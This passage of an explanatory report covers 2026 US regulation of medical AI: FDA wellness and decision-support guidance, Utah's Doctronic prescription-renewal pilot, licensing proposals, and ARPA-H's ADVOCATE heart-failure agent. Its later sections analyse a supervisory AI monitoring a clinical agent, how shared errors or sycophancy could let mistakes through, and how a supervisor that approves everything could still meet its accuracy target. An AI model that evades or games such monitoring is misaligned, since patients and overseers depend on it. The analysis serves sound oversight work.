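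In its January guidance, the FDA dropped the first argument, since a product can now estimate blood pressure solely for wellness. It largely kept the second, so a product advertised as giving medical-grade readings would still fall under the device rules. It did not explain whether the third still applies. In its new wristband example, the FDA treats blood pressure monitoring as posing no safety risk that needs specific controls, provided the values are valid. But in the same document, it still advises makers to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type. That was part of its case against Whoop, and the FDA still regulates blood pressure monitors.

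On June 17, 2026, the FDA closed the case. In its letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), the agency wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified," citing the new guidance and changes Whoop had made to the product and its labeling. The letter does not describe those changes and does not cover other products or later versions.

Whoop says it trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings, SGB Online reported. The FDA's warning described the danger of inaccurate readings in general but did not allege that Whoop's were inaccurate. Whoop has joined Medicare's ACCESS program, but under the wellness policy it could not promote the wellness version of the feature as a way to manage its Medicare patients' high blood pressure, because that is a medical use.

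### Speed and unchecked readings

Supporters of the changes have a good case that the old policies were inconsistent. Large companies had long sold, without FDA review, watches that alert users to a high or low heart rate. When smaller and more cautious companies asked about similar features, the FDA told them they were making devices, in Gonzalez and Newberger's experience. A clear written policy gives both the same rules. It also spares a company the cost and delay of an application for a feature that does little more than show how sleep and exercise affect the body.

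The National Law Review reported that an industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to rescind its 2022 guidance on decision support software because it departed so far from the draft on which the public had commented. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, complained in April 2024 that the 2022 guidance deviated from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc. The 2026 guidance eased those complaints, but the FDA issued it without first publishing a draft.

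However, the FDA will often have no way of knowing whether a wellness product works. The maker's own testing can count as validation, and the agency does not intend to examine these products, require makers to register them, or enforce the rule that manufacturers report injuries and malfunctions. If a wristband's estimates were badly wrong, the FDA might learn of it only from customers, doctors or the press. The agency cautions that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

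A wristband that met the customary accuracy standard for blood pressure cuffs could still falsely reassure some users. The standard allows errors with a standard deviation of 8 points. With errors of that size and no overall bias, about one reading in ten would fall below 130 for people whose true systolic pressure was 140. Approved home cuffs have the same problem, but their makers must show the FDA that they meet a standard, and doctors advise people to take several readings. A wristband might also prompt people who never check their blood pressure to see a doctor. Neither guidance document includes an estimate of how this benefit compares with the harm from wrong readings.

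The main danger of decision support software is that clinicians will trust answers they have not checked. The legal test is whether the maker intends to let a professional review the basis for a recommendation, not whether the professional does so. The FDA considers this overreliance, called automation bias, mainly when deciding which software to regulate, and it singles out urgent decisions. But overreliance is also likely in repetitive work where the software is nearly always right, such as clearing a queue of prescription renewals.

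Language models make the independent review criterion harder to apply. A program that matches a patient's test results to a published guideline can show each step, but a language model can produce an equally clear explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data, their validation studies and any missing information about the patient. This would help a doctor judge the software in general, but would be less useful for recognizing when a usually reliable model is wrong about a particular patient.

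Developers also decide whether their own software qualifies. A company that believes only one treatment is appropriate can start selling without asking the FDA, and the agency may never see its reasoning. Although Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. They question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of safety. Decision support software still reaches patients through a licensed professional, a protection that people wearing wristbands don't have. A given error therefore seems riskier under the wellness changes, even though those products do less.

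### The guidance after Makary

Makary resigned on May 12, 2026. President Trump named Kyle Diamantas, the deputy commissioner for food, as acting head of the agency (Axios, *Marty Makary out as FDA chief*, 2026). In August, Trump chose a White House aide, Heidi Overton, as the next commissioner (WTOP News, *Trump picks Dr. Heidi Overton, a top White House aide*, 2026), but the White House withdrew the nomination in November (KSBY News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). On November 30, Kennedy announced that Sara Brenner would soon replace Diamantas, becoming acting head for the second time (Beach, *Kennedy appoints Sara Brenner to temporarily lead FDA*, 2026).

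*FDA Commissioner Dr. Marty Makary announced his resignation after a rocky year* (Perrone, 2026) reported that most of the programs Makary introduced had not gone through formal rulemaking and that a successor could easily overturn them. Another commissioner could also replace the two guidance documents as quickly as Makary did. So far the policy has stayed in place. The FDA closed the Whoop case five weeks after he resigned, and in September its website still listed the January text on decision support as current. The new framework for AI that Makary promised at CES has been slower to appear, and the discussion paper on generative AI that the FDA published in August is at most a first step toward it.

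## The Utah launch in January 2026 and the question of federal authority

Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah in December 2025, without publicity and more than a month into its 12-month agreement. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions*, Zach Boyd of the Office of AI Policy said the company had brought the idea to the state about five months earlier. That would mean they agreed on the contract in two or three months.

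The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026. It hoped to prevent lapses in treatment, reduce avoidable hospital visits and cut costs. The Utah Department of Commerce promised to publish findings on adherence (whether patients take their drugs as prescribed), safety, workflow and spending. The measures in the contract do not include adherence, hospital visits or costs, so the state would need more data than Doctronic is required to supply.

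Margaret Busse, the department's executive director, said the pilot could show where AI can responsibly handle low-risk medical tasks (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*). Boyd told the Tribune that the state takes no position on whether people should like the business, which is hard to reconcile with a state news release headed "Groundbreaking Partnership."

Patients paid $4, and the company said their prescriptions were almost always ready within 30 minutes. The founders said tens of thousands of Utahns could use the service in its first year, and they hoped to add some new prescriptions later, such as antibiotics. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* recounts that when a reporter tried to renew a normally eligible drug, the service refused and transferred the reporter to a doctor by video. The refusal may have been right, because the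 reporter had recently refilled the prescription.

Doctronic's founders said in March that clinicians were still reviewing every prescription (Aguilar, 2026, *Buzzy AI doctor startup raises funds, will meet FDA*), and Perrone reported the same in July. Some early coverage said that no doctor was involved, but that was the plan for later phases.

### First reactions

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Nolan that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, and that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. Doctronic's 99.2% agreement figure came from urgent care. If it held for renewals, the AI and a clinician would disagree in 160 of every 20,000 cases, though many of those disagreements might be harmless.

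Michelle McOmber, who heads the Utah Medical Association, asked how the AI would know that a doctor had meant a prescription as a temporary trial. For example, a doctor might prescribe a month of an acid-reducing drug to see whether it relieves a patient's cough, and the dispensing record could look like the start of long-term treatment. Doctronic's interview asks whether the drug is working, but a patient whose cough has cleared up may say yes without realizing that the doctor planned to stop the drug.

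The consumer group Public Citizen objected on the day of the announcement. In *Utah Pilot Program for Medication Renewals with AI Perverts Medical Practice*, Robert Steinbrook, director of its Health Research Group, argued that AI should not renew prescriptions on its own. He also doubted that human review would help much, because clinicians tend to approve whatever a computer recommends, and said the FDA could not "look the other way."

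### Whether the software is a device

Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the sandbox law, said in the state's announcement that the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device." Doctronic similarly told Aguilar (2026) for *AI doctors are coming. Should FDA make sure they're safe?* that its renewals were the practice of medicine and therefore exempt from FDA authority. After interviewing more than a dozen executives, legal scholars and policy experts, Aguilar concluded that the exemption was much less clear and that Doctronic might be planning to market an unauthorized device.

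The argument for federal authority starts with the definition of a device, which includes software intended to diagnose or treat disease. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a description of Doctronic's system as one that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow." That description makes it hard to maintain that the software has no medical purpose. According to *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2026), the law professors Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that the system "should probably be considered a device."

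Doctronic disagrees, but a maker's label does not determine whether its software is a medical device. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law center at Harvard, made this point about OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, whose marketing says it is not a diagnostic tool. Congress has excluded administrative software from the device definition, but Doctronic would struggle to argue that renewals are administrative because its main defense is that its software practices medicine.

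The FDA has treated comparable software as a device. It admitted Cadence's program for adjusting blood pressure drugs to TEMPO. On December 23, 2025, it cleared UpDoc, a program for managing insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Both programs help clinicians change a patient's treatment, while Doctronic's can only continue it. That difference may justify a lighter review, but it doesn't obviously exclude Doctronic's system from the definition of a device.

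### Whether the decision support exclusion applies

Doctronic would have serious difficulty meeting two of the four criteria for the decision support exclusion: the software must advise a health care professional, and that professional must be able to review the basis for the advice.

In the pilot's first phase, Doctronic has a reasonable argument on both points because a physician examines each case before the order reaches a pharmacy. However, the AI also deals directly with patients and can refuse a request, and the FDA treats software that advises patients as a device. In the later phases, the AI has no professional to advise when the decision is made, so the exclusion almost certainly does not apply.

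*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) concludes that the pilot's use of AI meets the definition of a device under FDA guidance. Doctronic's public argument relies on the states' authority over medicine rather than on the exclusion from that definition for software that supports a professional's decisions. That is probably wise, since the company aims to remove the professional from individual decisions.

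### Whether an AI can be a licensed practitioner

Federal drug law creates a separate problem, which would remain even if the software were not a device. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law," or as a refill the prescriber has authorized. A drug dispensed any other way counts as misbranded, and selling it can be a crime. The immediate legal risk therefore falls on the pharmacy, which did not sign Utah's agreement.

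In the University of Illinois' *Paper: Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*, Gerke says the plain text requires a licensed human. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen are more cautious in their journal article, writing that it remains unclear whether "practitioner" can include a nonhuman entity. Steinbrook expects that Congress or the courts may have to resolve this question.

Utah has two possible answers. The first is that "licensed by law" refers mainly to state law. Nurse practitioners can prescribe because states gave them that power, and federal law accepts the states' decision. Utah could argue that it has done the same for an AI. The weakness in this argument is that Utah has not licensed Doctronic's AI and has only promised not to punish unlicensed practice.

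The second answer is that a human still prescribes, because a physician's name is on every order. This argument is strong in the first phase but less convincing later, when the physician will have approved only a general protocol. No court appears to have ruled on whether an order issued under such a protocol counts as a practitioner's prescription.

### The case for leaving it to the states

Utah and Doctronic maintain that the power to prescribe falls under medical licensing, which is a state matter. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) agrees and says the FDA has left Doctronic alone largely because the agency does not regulate medical practice. The FDA has not publicly given that reason.

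Groups that draft model laws for states go further. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would have states license AI as a health care provider. The institute prefers to regulate the service instead of the code, and would require insurance so that injured patients have recourse. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* likewise describes clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device."

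States decide who may practice medicine, but software that prescribes is also a product. Congress has told the FDA not to interfere when practitioners prescribe or use a "legally marketed" device for their patients. This rule protects a doctor's choice among devices already lawfully on sale, but it does not let a company sell one without the FDA's permission. Doctronic also told Aguilar that it plans partnerships with health systems, insurers and digital health companies that want to use its technology, which makes it look more like a company selling a product.

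Utah's two main defenses are also hard to reconcile. The AI needs a license if it is the doctor, but the "doctor, not device" argument is much weaker if a human physician is the doctor and the AI is a tool. A state law licensing AI would strengthen Utah's position under federal drug law, but it could not change the federal definition of a device.

A state also cannot waive federal law. The summary of the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) mentions state and federal restrictions and says Utah officials "waived those requirements," but the officials could waive only the state restrictions. The agreement leaves Doctronic's federal duties in place. State-licensed cannabis shops operated for years in a similar position, while the federal government mostly chose not to prosecute them.

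The device argument therefore looks stronger than Doctronic admits, particularly for the later phases. The drug law argument is more evenly balanced, because federal law depends on state licensing and a physician remains formally responsible. No court appears to have ruled on either argument.

### What the FDA has said and done

The FDA had made no public comment on the pilot by mid-April 2026, according to Bressman. Doctronic told Aguilar in March that it was preparing for an introductory meeting with the agency. When Perrone asked in July whether the company had sought the FDA's permission, its executives would not say. Doctronic's business depends on a regulatory waiver, but Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, said, "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side."

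An FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Perrone reported that the FDA had indicated it would take a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration. The spokesperson's statement neither approved Utah's pilot nor placed it outside the FDA's authority.

The statement also needs some explanation because UpDoc announced in June that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models, as the law firm McGuireWoods reported. The FDA may not regard UpDoc's program, which is limited to managing insulin, as a chatbot. Either way, the clearance shows that a company whose software helps manage a drug can go through the agency's ordinary review.

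The FDA's August 18 discussion paper on generative AI devices posed 26 questions and was neither draft nor final guidance, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). Covington (2026) explains that the paper bases a function's risk on how strongly the function directs the user or acts on its own, and on the consequences of a wrong output. By that test, Doctronic's system becomes riskier when physicians stop approving orders in advance, even if its code stays the same. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner would also count as riskier than wrongly renewing a vitamin.

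The FDA took comments until October 19 (FDA, 2026). It received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies. The AMA has separately called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. As of early December, the FDA does not appear to have authorized Doctronic's system, taken action against it, or announced a decision on whether it is a device.

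The FDA's silence protects Doctronic less than a formal exemption would. The agency has published no terms for Doctronic like those it sets for manufacturers in TEMPO, so a new commissioner could act against the company without reversing a stated policy.

The FDA has not acted against Doctronic, which for now largely allows the pilot to continue. Private citizens cannot sue to enforce federal drug and device law, so enforcement depends mainly on the federal government. Gerke and colleagues wrote that "nothing will happen" if the FDA does not act against Doctronic.

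### The Healthy Technology Act

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced a bill in January 2025 that would settle whether AI can count as a licensed practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act would amend federal drug law so that AI could qualify as a practitioner if a state had authorized it by statute to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorized the technology.

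Doctronic's system would probably fail the second condition today, because the FDA has not announced any authorization for it. Whether it meets the first is debatable, since Utah's statute allows the state to make agreements with companies but does not name AI as a prescriber. The bill would therefore legalize AI prescribing in general without legalizing the Utah pilot as it stands. Because it would require permission from both the state and the FDA, the two would not have to compete for authority.

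Bressman argues that the bill's existence suggests the law is at least unsettled until the bill passes. That is only weak evidence, since legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm what they think the law already allows. The bill had not left committee by April 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Bressman's proposal to license clinical AI

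Bressman would create a license designed for software rather than argue over whether it is a device or a doctor. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) notes that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. A program that reads one type of scan produces a limited set of answers to check. A language model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and counsel the patient in one conversation, which is closer to the range of a clinician's work.

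Under the proposal, the developer would obtain a license for the base model, and the licensing authority would define the model's scope of practice. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* explains that the model would have to meet minimum performance standards and complete a period of supervised work in an accredited clinic. It would then be retested regularly. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, the authority could restrict, suspend or revoke the license and would keep a public database of disciplined models.

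A renewal system might start with a license for cholesterol drugs only, with a physician approving every order. The physician and the clinic would be liable for errors at this stage. If the system performed well, the authority could let it renew those drugs without a physician's approval, and liability would shift to the developer.

Utah's three phases look similar, but Bressman objects to how the state set them up. In Health Affairs, Bressman describes an approach in which companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and study performance after launch. Bressman compares this with American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed wide differences in the quality of medical schools and led to common standards. Bressman wants a central authority to set the standards for AI and test it before any patient is at risk, looking for known faults such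 as invented facts, a tendency to agree with the user, and unpredictable performance. Exam scores would not be enough, because a model can score well and still have all of these faults.

In their editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the proposal a clever thought experiment but questioned who would be responsible for the AI and whether regulators would have enough expertise. Responsibility is a serious problem for a service like Doctronic's, because its safety depends on the formulary, the interview and the escalation rules as well as the language model. If one company built the model and another built everything around it, a license for the base model would cover only part of what patients rely on.

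The authority would also have to decide which software updates require a new test, since a company can replace its model overnight, while a doctor changes little in the month after passing an exam. Discipline would be harder too. Suspending a widely used model could interrupt care for thousands of people at once, rather than for one doctor's patients, so regulators might hesitate to do it even when they had good reason.

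A rival proposal makes the hospital or clinic that uses the AI responsible for checking it. Bergman, who supports this proposal, said in an interview with Penn LDI that institutions must test each tool on their own patients because good results reported by a vendor may not hold elsewhere. Bressman agreed that health systems need to develop their own oversight. This could work in a large hospital that buys software from a vendor, but it would add little in Utah's renewal pilot, where Doctronic supplies both the software and the physicians who review it.

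Congress or the states would also have to create the licensing system, which could take years. *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* (2026) quotes another expert, McCoy, on the mismatch between slow legislation and fast-moving technology.

The FDA may adopt part of the idea without a new law. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency asked in an August paper for views on reviewing generative AI devices by their competence. This would make the agency's work more like a medical board's. Some legal experts have raised concerns about its authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

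## ARPA-H's ADVOCATE program for an AI that treats heart failure, from January 2026

Doctronic maintains that its software does not need the FDA's permission. Meanwhile, the federal government is paying other companies to seek that permission for software that would do more. On January 13, 2026, the research agency ARPA-H asked for proposals for ADVOCATE, a program to develop an AI that manages heart disease around the clock and can change patients' prescriptions. *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) sets out the program's terms.

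### Why ARPA-H chose heart failure

Congress modeled ARPA-H on DARPA, the defense research agency. A program manager sets a goal, pays several teams to pursue it for a limited time, and drops those that fall behind. Haider Warraich, a practicing cardiologist who previously worked at the FDA, manages ADVOCATE.

ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page attributes more than 200,000 American deaths a year to preventable effects of cardiovascular disease, even though many treatments are simple and inexpensive. Part of the problem is access to specialists. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found no practicing cardiologist in 1,454 of the country's 3,143 counties. Those counties are mostly rural, so they hold far fewer than half of all patients.

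About 7.7 million Americans have heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs and fluid tends to build up. Doctors treat it with four classes of drugs. They start with low doses and raise them over several months, checking blood pressure, kidney function and other blood tests at each step. Hodson reports that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were taking the recommended doses of at least three of these classes. Some patients cannot tolerate full doses, but side effects alone are unlikely to explain such a low figure. The repeated adjustments take more clinician time than most practices have.

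Warraich also had a regulatory reason for the choice, explaining in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorize a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure. It is unclear whether many low-risk health apps count as devices under the law. A product that changes a patient's heart drugs clearly does, so ARPA-H and the FDA can use it to work out what evidence the FDA needs for generative AI. The law allows ARPA-H to reimburse the FDA for helping to speed up the development of health technologies.

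### The agent, its supervisor and the trials

A doctor would prescribe the agent to a patient, who could reach it through an app, a website, phone calls or texts. It would draw on the patient's electronic health record and home devices such as scales and blood pressure cuffs. The agent could answer questions, move appointments, give advice on diet and exercise, and suggest diagnoses. It would also manage prescription orders and change existing prescriptions for heart failure, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm.

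A supervisory agent would monitor the first agent. It would examine what the patient reports and what the first agent proposes, then estimate the urgency of the case, the first agent's uncertainty, and the risks of acting and of doing nothing. It could let an action proceed, send it to a clinician, or switch the first agent to a safe mode if that agent's reasoning deteriorated. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to work with other diseases and other companies' software. Warraich expects it to be harder to build than the first agent.

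The supervisor is meant to replace the usual practice of having a clinician approve each output before it affects a patient. ARPA-H told applicants in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that "more automation is preferred" for both systems. But the health systems that use the agent will decide what it may do alone, and they must require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. They will also run randomized trials comparing the agent with usual care.

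### Four pounds in three days

Suppose a 72-year-old woman with heart failure weighs herself each morning on a connected scale. Over three days, her weight rises from 160 to 164 pounds. She takes all four recommended types of drug, along with furosemide, a diuretic that makes the kidneys remove fluid.

Such a fast gain usually means fluid, but the agent should first check that the gain is real. She may have moved the scale onto a carpet or weighed herself in heavy clothes. The agent should then ask whether she is short of breath, sleeps on more pillows than usual, or has swollen ankles. It also needs to look for a cause, such as missed tablets, very salty food, or newly started ibuprofen, which makes the body retain fluid and can harm the kidneys.

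If she is breathless at rest, has chest pain or has fainted, the agent should tell her to call an ambulance and should alert her clinicians immediately. If she only gets a little breathless on the stairs, a common response is to raise the dose of her diuretic, furosemide, for a few days, but that could be dangerous if her blood pressure is already low or her kidney function is getting worse. If her last blood test is seven weeks old, the agent could arrange a new one, but someone still has to decide whether she can safely take more furosemide before the result arrives.

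The agent should also postpone any planned increase in her beta-blocker, one of the four recommended drug types, because a higher dose can worsen heart failure while fluid is building up.

The supervisor would receive her weights, her answers and the proposed dose. It might flag the change as too risky because the blood test is old, and pass the case to a nurse or doctor, who would need a short summary of her weights, symptoms, blood pressure, current drugs, last test results and proposed dose. If the order went ahead, the agent would have to check her weight over the next few mornings, arrange another blood test, and return her to the usual dose, because she could become dehydrated if she stayed on the new one.

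Doctronic's AI may only renew prescriptions, which means deciding whether a patient can continue with drugs she has tolerated for months. To change a dose, ADVOCATE's agent must choose the drug, the amount and the end date, using measurements that can shift within days. Too little furosemide could put a patient in the hospital with fluid in her lungs, while too much could make her faint or injure her kidneys. Rahul Deo, chief medical officer of Atman Health, one of the companies in the program, warned that a single wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department (Hodson).

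### Earlier trials of adjusting drugs

The strongest evidence for adjusting heart failure drugs faster comes from STRONG-HF, a trial published in 2022. It randomly assigned 1,078 patients who had been hospitalized with heart failure to usual care or to rapid dose increases with frequent visits. Within 180 days, 15.2% of the rapid group had died or returned to the hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% of the usual-care group. Adverse events were more common with rapid increases (41% against 29% after 90 days), but serious ones were not. The trial supports ARPA-H's goal, but clinicians adjusted the doses, and they examined the patients and tested their blood at the visits, so it does not show that software could raise doses as safely.

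Software that only advises doctors has had a modest effect. In the PROMPT-HF trial, also published in 2022, some doctors saw an alert listing recommended drugs that their heart failure patients were not taking. Among 1,310 outpatients, 26% of those whose doctors saw the alert were prescribed another class of drug within 30 days, compared with 19% of the rest. Some patients who were not prescribed another drug may have had good reasons not to take more. Still, the result helps explain why ARPA-H wants an agent that can act as well as advise.

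In a small Stanford trial published in 2023, researchers randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to standard care or to a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin dose under a protocol set by clinicians. The typical patient reached a suitable dose in 15 days with the assistant but had not reached one after eight weeks with standard care. But insulin is easier to adjust than heart failure drugs because a blood sugar reading soon shows whether the dose was too high or too low. Heart failure treatment involves several interacting drugs, and no single measurement reveals a mistake as quickly.

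None of these trials tested a language model that adjusts heart failure drugs. Kaiser Permanente, which will run one of ADVOCATE's trials, describes its study as the first systematic randomized assessment of agentic AI for heart failure care in the United States. Manesh Patel, a cardiologist at the Duke Clinical Research Institute who leads another part of the program, said AI in medicine has "great promise but little proof."

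### The teams and the money

On September 9, 2026, ARPA-H announced six teams, about three months later than it had planned.

| Team | Task | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Patient-facing agent | A language model talks to patients, while a separate rules engine makes the clinical decisions |
| Tempus AI | Patient-facing agent | Extends the company's Olivia health app with continuous monitoring and a deeper analysis when a patient's health changes |
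| UpDoc | Patient-facing agent | Rules built by clinicians check every action the AI proposes before it takes effect |
| Stanford University | Supervisory agent | Filters out unusual cases, applies fixed rules, then uses an auditing agent for closer study |
| Duke University | Trials | Tests the agents in five health systems and at rural sites |
| Kaiser Permanente | Trials | Tests the agents across as many as 21 medical centers in Northern California |

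The program has a budget of $62.7 million over four years, and ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million of that in the first year. Kaiser can receive up to $16 million, and Tempus (2026) announced an award of up to $9.5 million. UpDoc, which is working with Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, can receive up to $9.2 million (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). UpDoc already has FDA clearance for its insulin software.

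ARPA-H estimates that ADVOCATE, if it succeeds, would save $28 billion a year in heart failure care alone. That is about $3,600 a year for each American with the condition, so saving that much would require a considerable drop in hospital stays.

Two of the three companies building the patient-facing agent do not let the language model make the final clinical decision. Atman's rules engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses, and it records the reasons for each recommendation. It should always give the same answer when given the same facts, which makes it much easier for a cardiologist or the FDA to check. But the language model still has to extract those facts from a conversation. If a patient says she feels "a bit puffy" and the model does not record swollen ankles, the engine could apply its rules correctly and still choose the wrong dose.

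ARPA-H chose only Stanford's team to build the supervisor, so the program has no other supervisor in development if that system falls short. The agency has more room with the patient-facing agents, since it can drop a weak one and still have two others.

### Timetable, targets and the FDA

The program is due to last 39 months. If that period began with the September announcement, the first prototypes are due around March 2027. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the outside evaluator, would begin testing them on invented patient records around June, and ARPA-H could drop teams in September 2027. A second evaluation in mid-2028 would compare the agents with cardiologists, using people with real or simulated medical histories. The trials in health systems would then run until about December 2029.

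The targets become stricter between the two evaluations.

| Measure | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy | No worse than cardiologists, on synthetic data | No worse than cardiologists, with simulated patients |
| Agent's actions that are appropriate | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Agent's triage decisions that are appropriate | Over 85% | Over 95% |
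| Agent's serious errors | Under 5% | Under 3% |
| Supervisor's ability to judge the agent's accuracy | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Supervisor's ability to judge urgency and risk | Over 90% | Over 97% |

A serious error rate just under 3% would be high for software that acts alone. The table of targets does not define a serious error or specify whether the rate is per decision, conversation or patient. If it is per decision and the software made 12 decisions about a patient in a year, the chance of at least one serious error would be about 31%, assuming errors are independent. The supervisor and clinicians should catch many of these errors. ARPA-H presumably chose the figure as a condition for continuing the research, and the FDA could demand a much lower rate before allowing sales.

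Companies must apply for FDA authorization within 24 months of being awarded a contract. Atman plans to discuss its evidence with the FDA in the first year and, at month 12, request an investigational device exemption for a clinical study. It would then submit a De Novo request for authorization. Before that, Atman will run its software at one center in shadow mode, recording what the software would have done while clinicians treat patients as usual.

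Under this schedule, the application comes before the most informative results. The large trials will measure hospital stays, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events, but they start only after the 24-month deadline. The FDA will therefore have to rely on the earlier studies, wait for the large trials, or authorize the agent on the condition that the company submits more evidence later.

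ARPA-H wants a different regulatory route for the supervisor, in which the FDA would qualify it as a medical device development tool and accept its measurements as evidence about other devices. This qualification suits a system that audits an agent's work. But a supervisor that blocks or releases a patient's prescription also affects treatment directly, so the FDA might regard it as a device that needs its own authorization.

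By early December 2026, the teams had been working for less than three months, and ARPA-H had posted no results on its program page.

### When the agent and the supervisor make the same mistake

A supervisor adds little protection if it misses the agent's errors. Suppose the agent makes 30 serious errors in 1,000 decisions. A supervisor that caught 95% of them would let one or two through. If both systems tended to miss similar errors and the supervisor caught only half, 15 would reach patients.

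ARPA-H requires the agent and its supervisor to be trained independently. A team applying to build both had to submit separate proposals, and each supervisor must work with another company's agent without changes to that agent. The agency wants to prevent sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with what it is given. Stanford's fixed rules should also catch some errors that two language models might share.

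The two systems can be only partly independent, though. ARPA-H ruled out building a foundation model (the large general-purpose model behind an agent) from scratch, and only a few companies make the best ones. Both systems will also learn from the same health systems' records and many of the same medical guidelines. If a patient's record omits a drug that another clinic prescribed, neither system will have that information.

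The supervisor's accuracy target could also hide this problem, as a high agreement rate could in Utah. If the target counts all the agent's decisions and 3% of them are wrong, a supervisor that approved everything would score 97% and pass. The Johns Hopkins evaluators can guard against this by reporting how many serious errors the supervisor catches and how many sound decisions it blocks. Their tests are supposed to include unusual cases designed to find both systems' limits.

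### Patients unlike those in the trials

ARPA-H requires a plan for enrolling participants who represent Americans with cardiovascular disease, and it emphasizes including older adults. It also chose health systems that differ in size, location and record software. Duke's group includes DCRI, Ohio State, Baylor Scott & White, Ochsner, MedStar-Georgetown and rural clinics. The group will compare the agents' performance with American Heart Association registries.

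Kaiser plans to enroll about 2,500 patients and give half of them AI-supported care. If 20% of the usual-care group went to the hospital during the study, a trial of that size could reliably detect a drop to about 16% in the AI group, provided it randomized patients individually. It would be much less likely to detect a rare fatal error or a benefit limited to one group, such as people over 80 with kidney disease.

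Kaiser's members also have insurance and can get their blood tests, prescriptions and specialist care from one organization. A patient in a county without a cardiologist may live an hour from the nearest laboratory. An AI agent can't safely raise the doses of some heart failure drugs without a recent potassium test, so software solves only part of the access problem that ARPA-H cites. Duke's rural sites will be the better test of whether the agent helps patients in such counties.

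ARPA-H includes both patients whose hearts pump weakly and patients whose hearts pump with normal strength but do not fill properly. The evidence for the four drug classes is much stronger in the first group. An agent that performs well on average could still prescribe too many drugs to the second group, so the trials need separate results for each.

### Responsibility for a wrong dose

In Fierce Healthcare, John Whyte of the American Medical Association raised the same concern about ADVOCATE as about Utah's pilot, that patients could be treated without clear physician oversight. ARPA-H responds that a clinician prescribes the agent, the health system controls it, and the supervisor keeps a complete log of its actions. The health systems must also name the teams accountable for managing the agent's risks.

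These arrangements make someone responsible for running the service, but they do not settle who pays when a patient is hurt. If the agent doubles a diuretic within the hospital's limits, the supervisor approves, and the patient's kidneys fail, the patient might sue the hospital, the doctor who prescribed the agent, the company that built it, or the supervisor's developer. The log could show which of them made the mistake, something many patients cannot establish now. FDA authorization would not resolve state licensing either.

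Kaiser may avoid much of this difficulty by keeping doctors involved. It plans to use the AI to suggest treatments "with appropriate cardiologist oversight" and to help patients and their doctors make decisions. This is a sensible start, though it would test a different product from the one ARPA-H wants. Better outcomes for Kaiser's patients would support giving cardiologists an AI adviser, but would not show that the agent is safe for patients who have no cardiologist.

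## The medical board's call for suspension and the state's answer, spring 2026

Utah decided how closely doctors would supervise Doctronic's AI without consulting its own medical licensing board. In April 2026, most of the board's members called for the pilot to stop.

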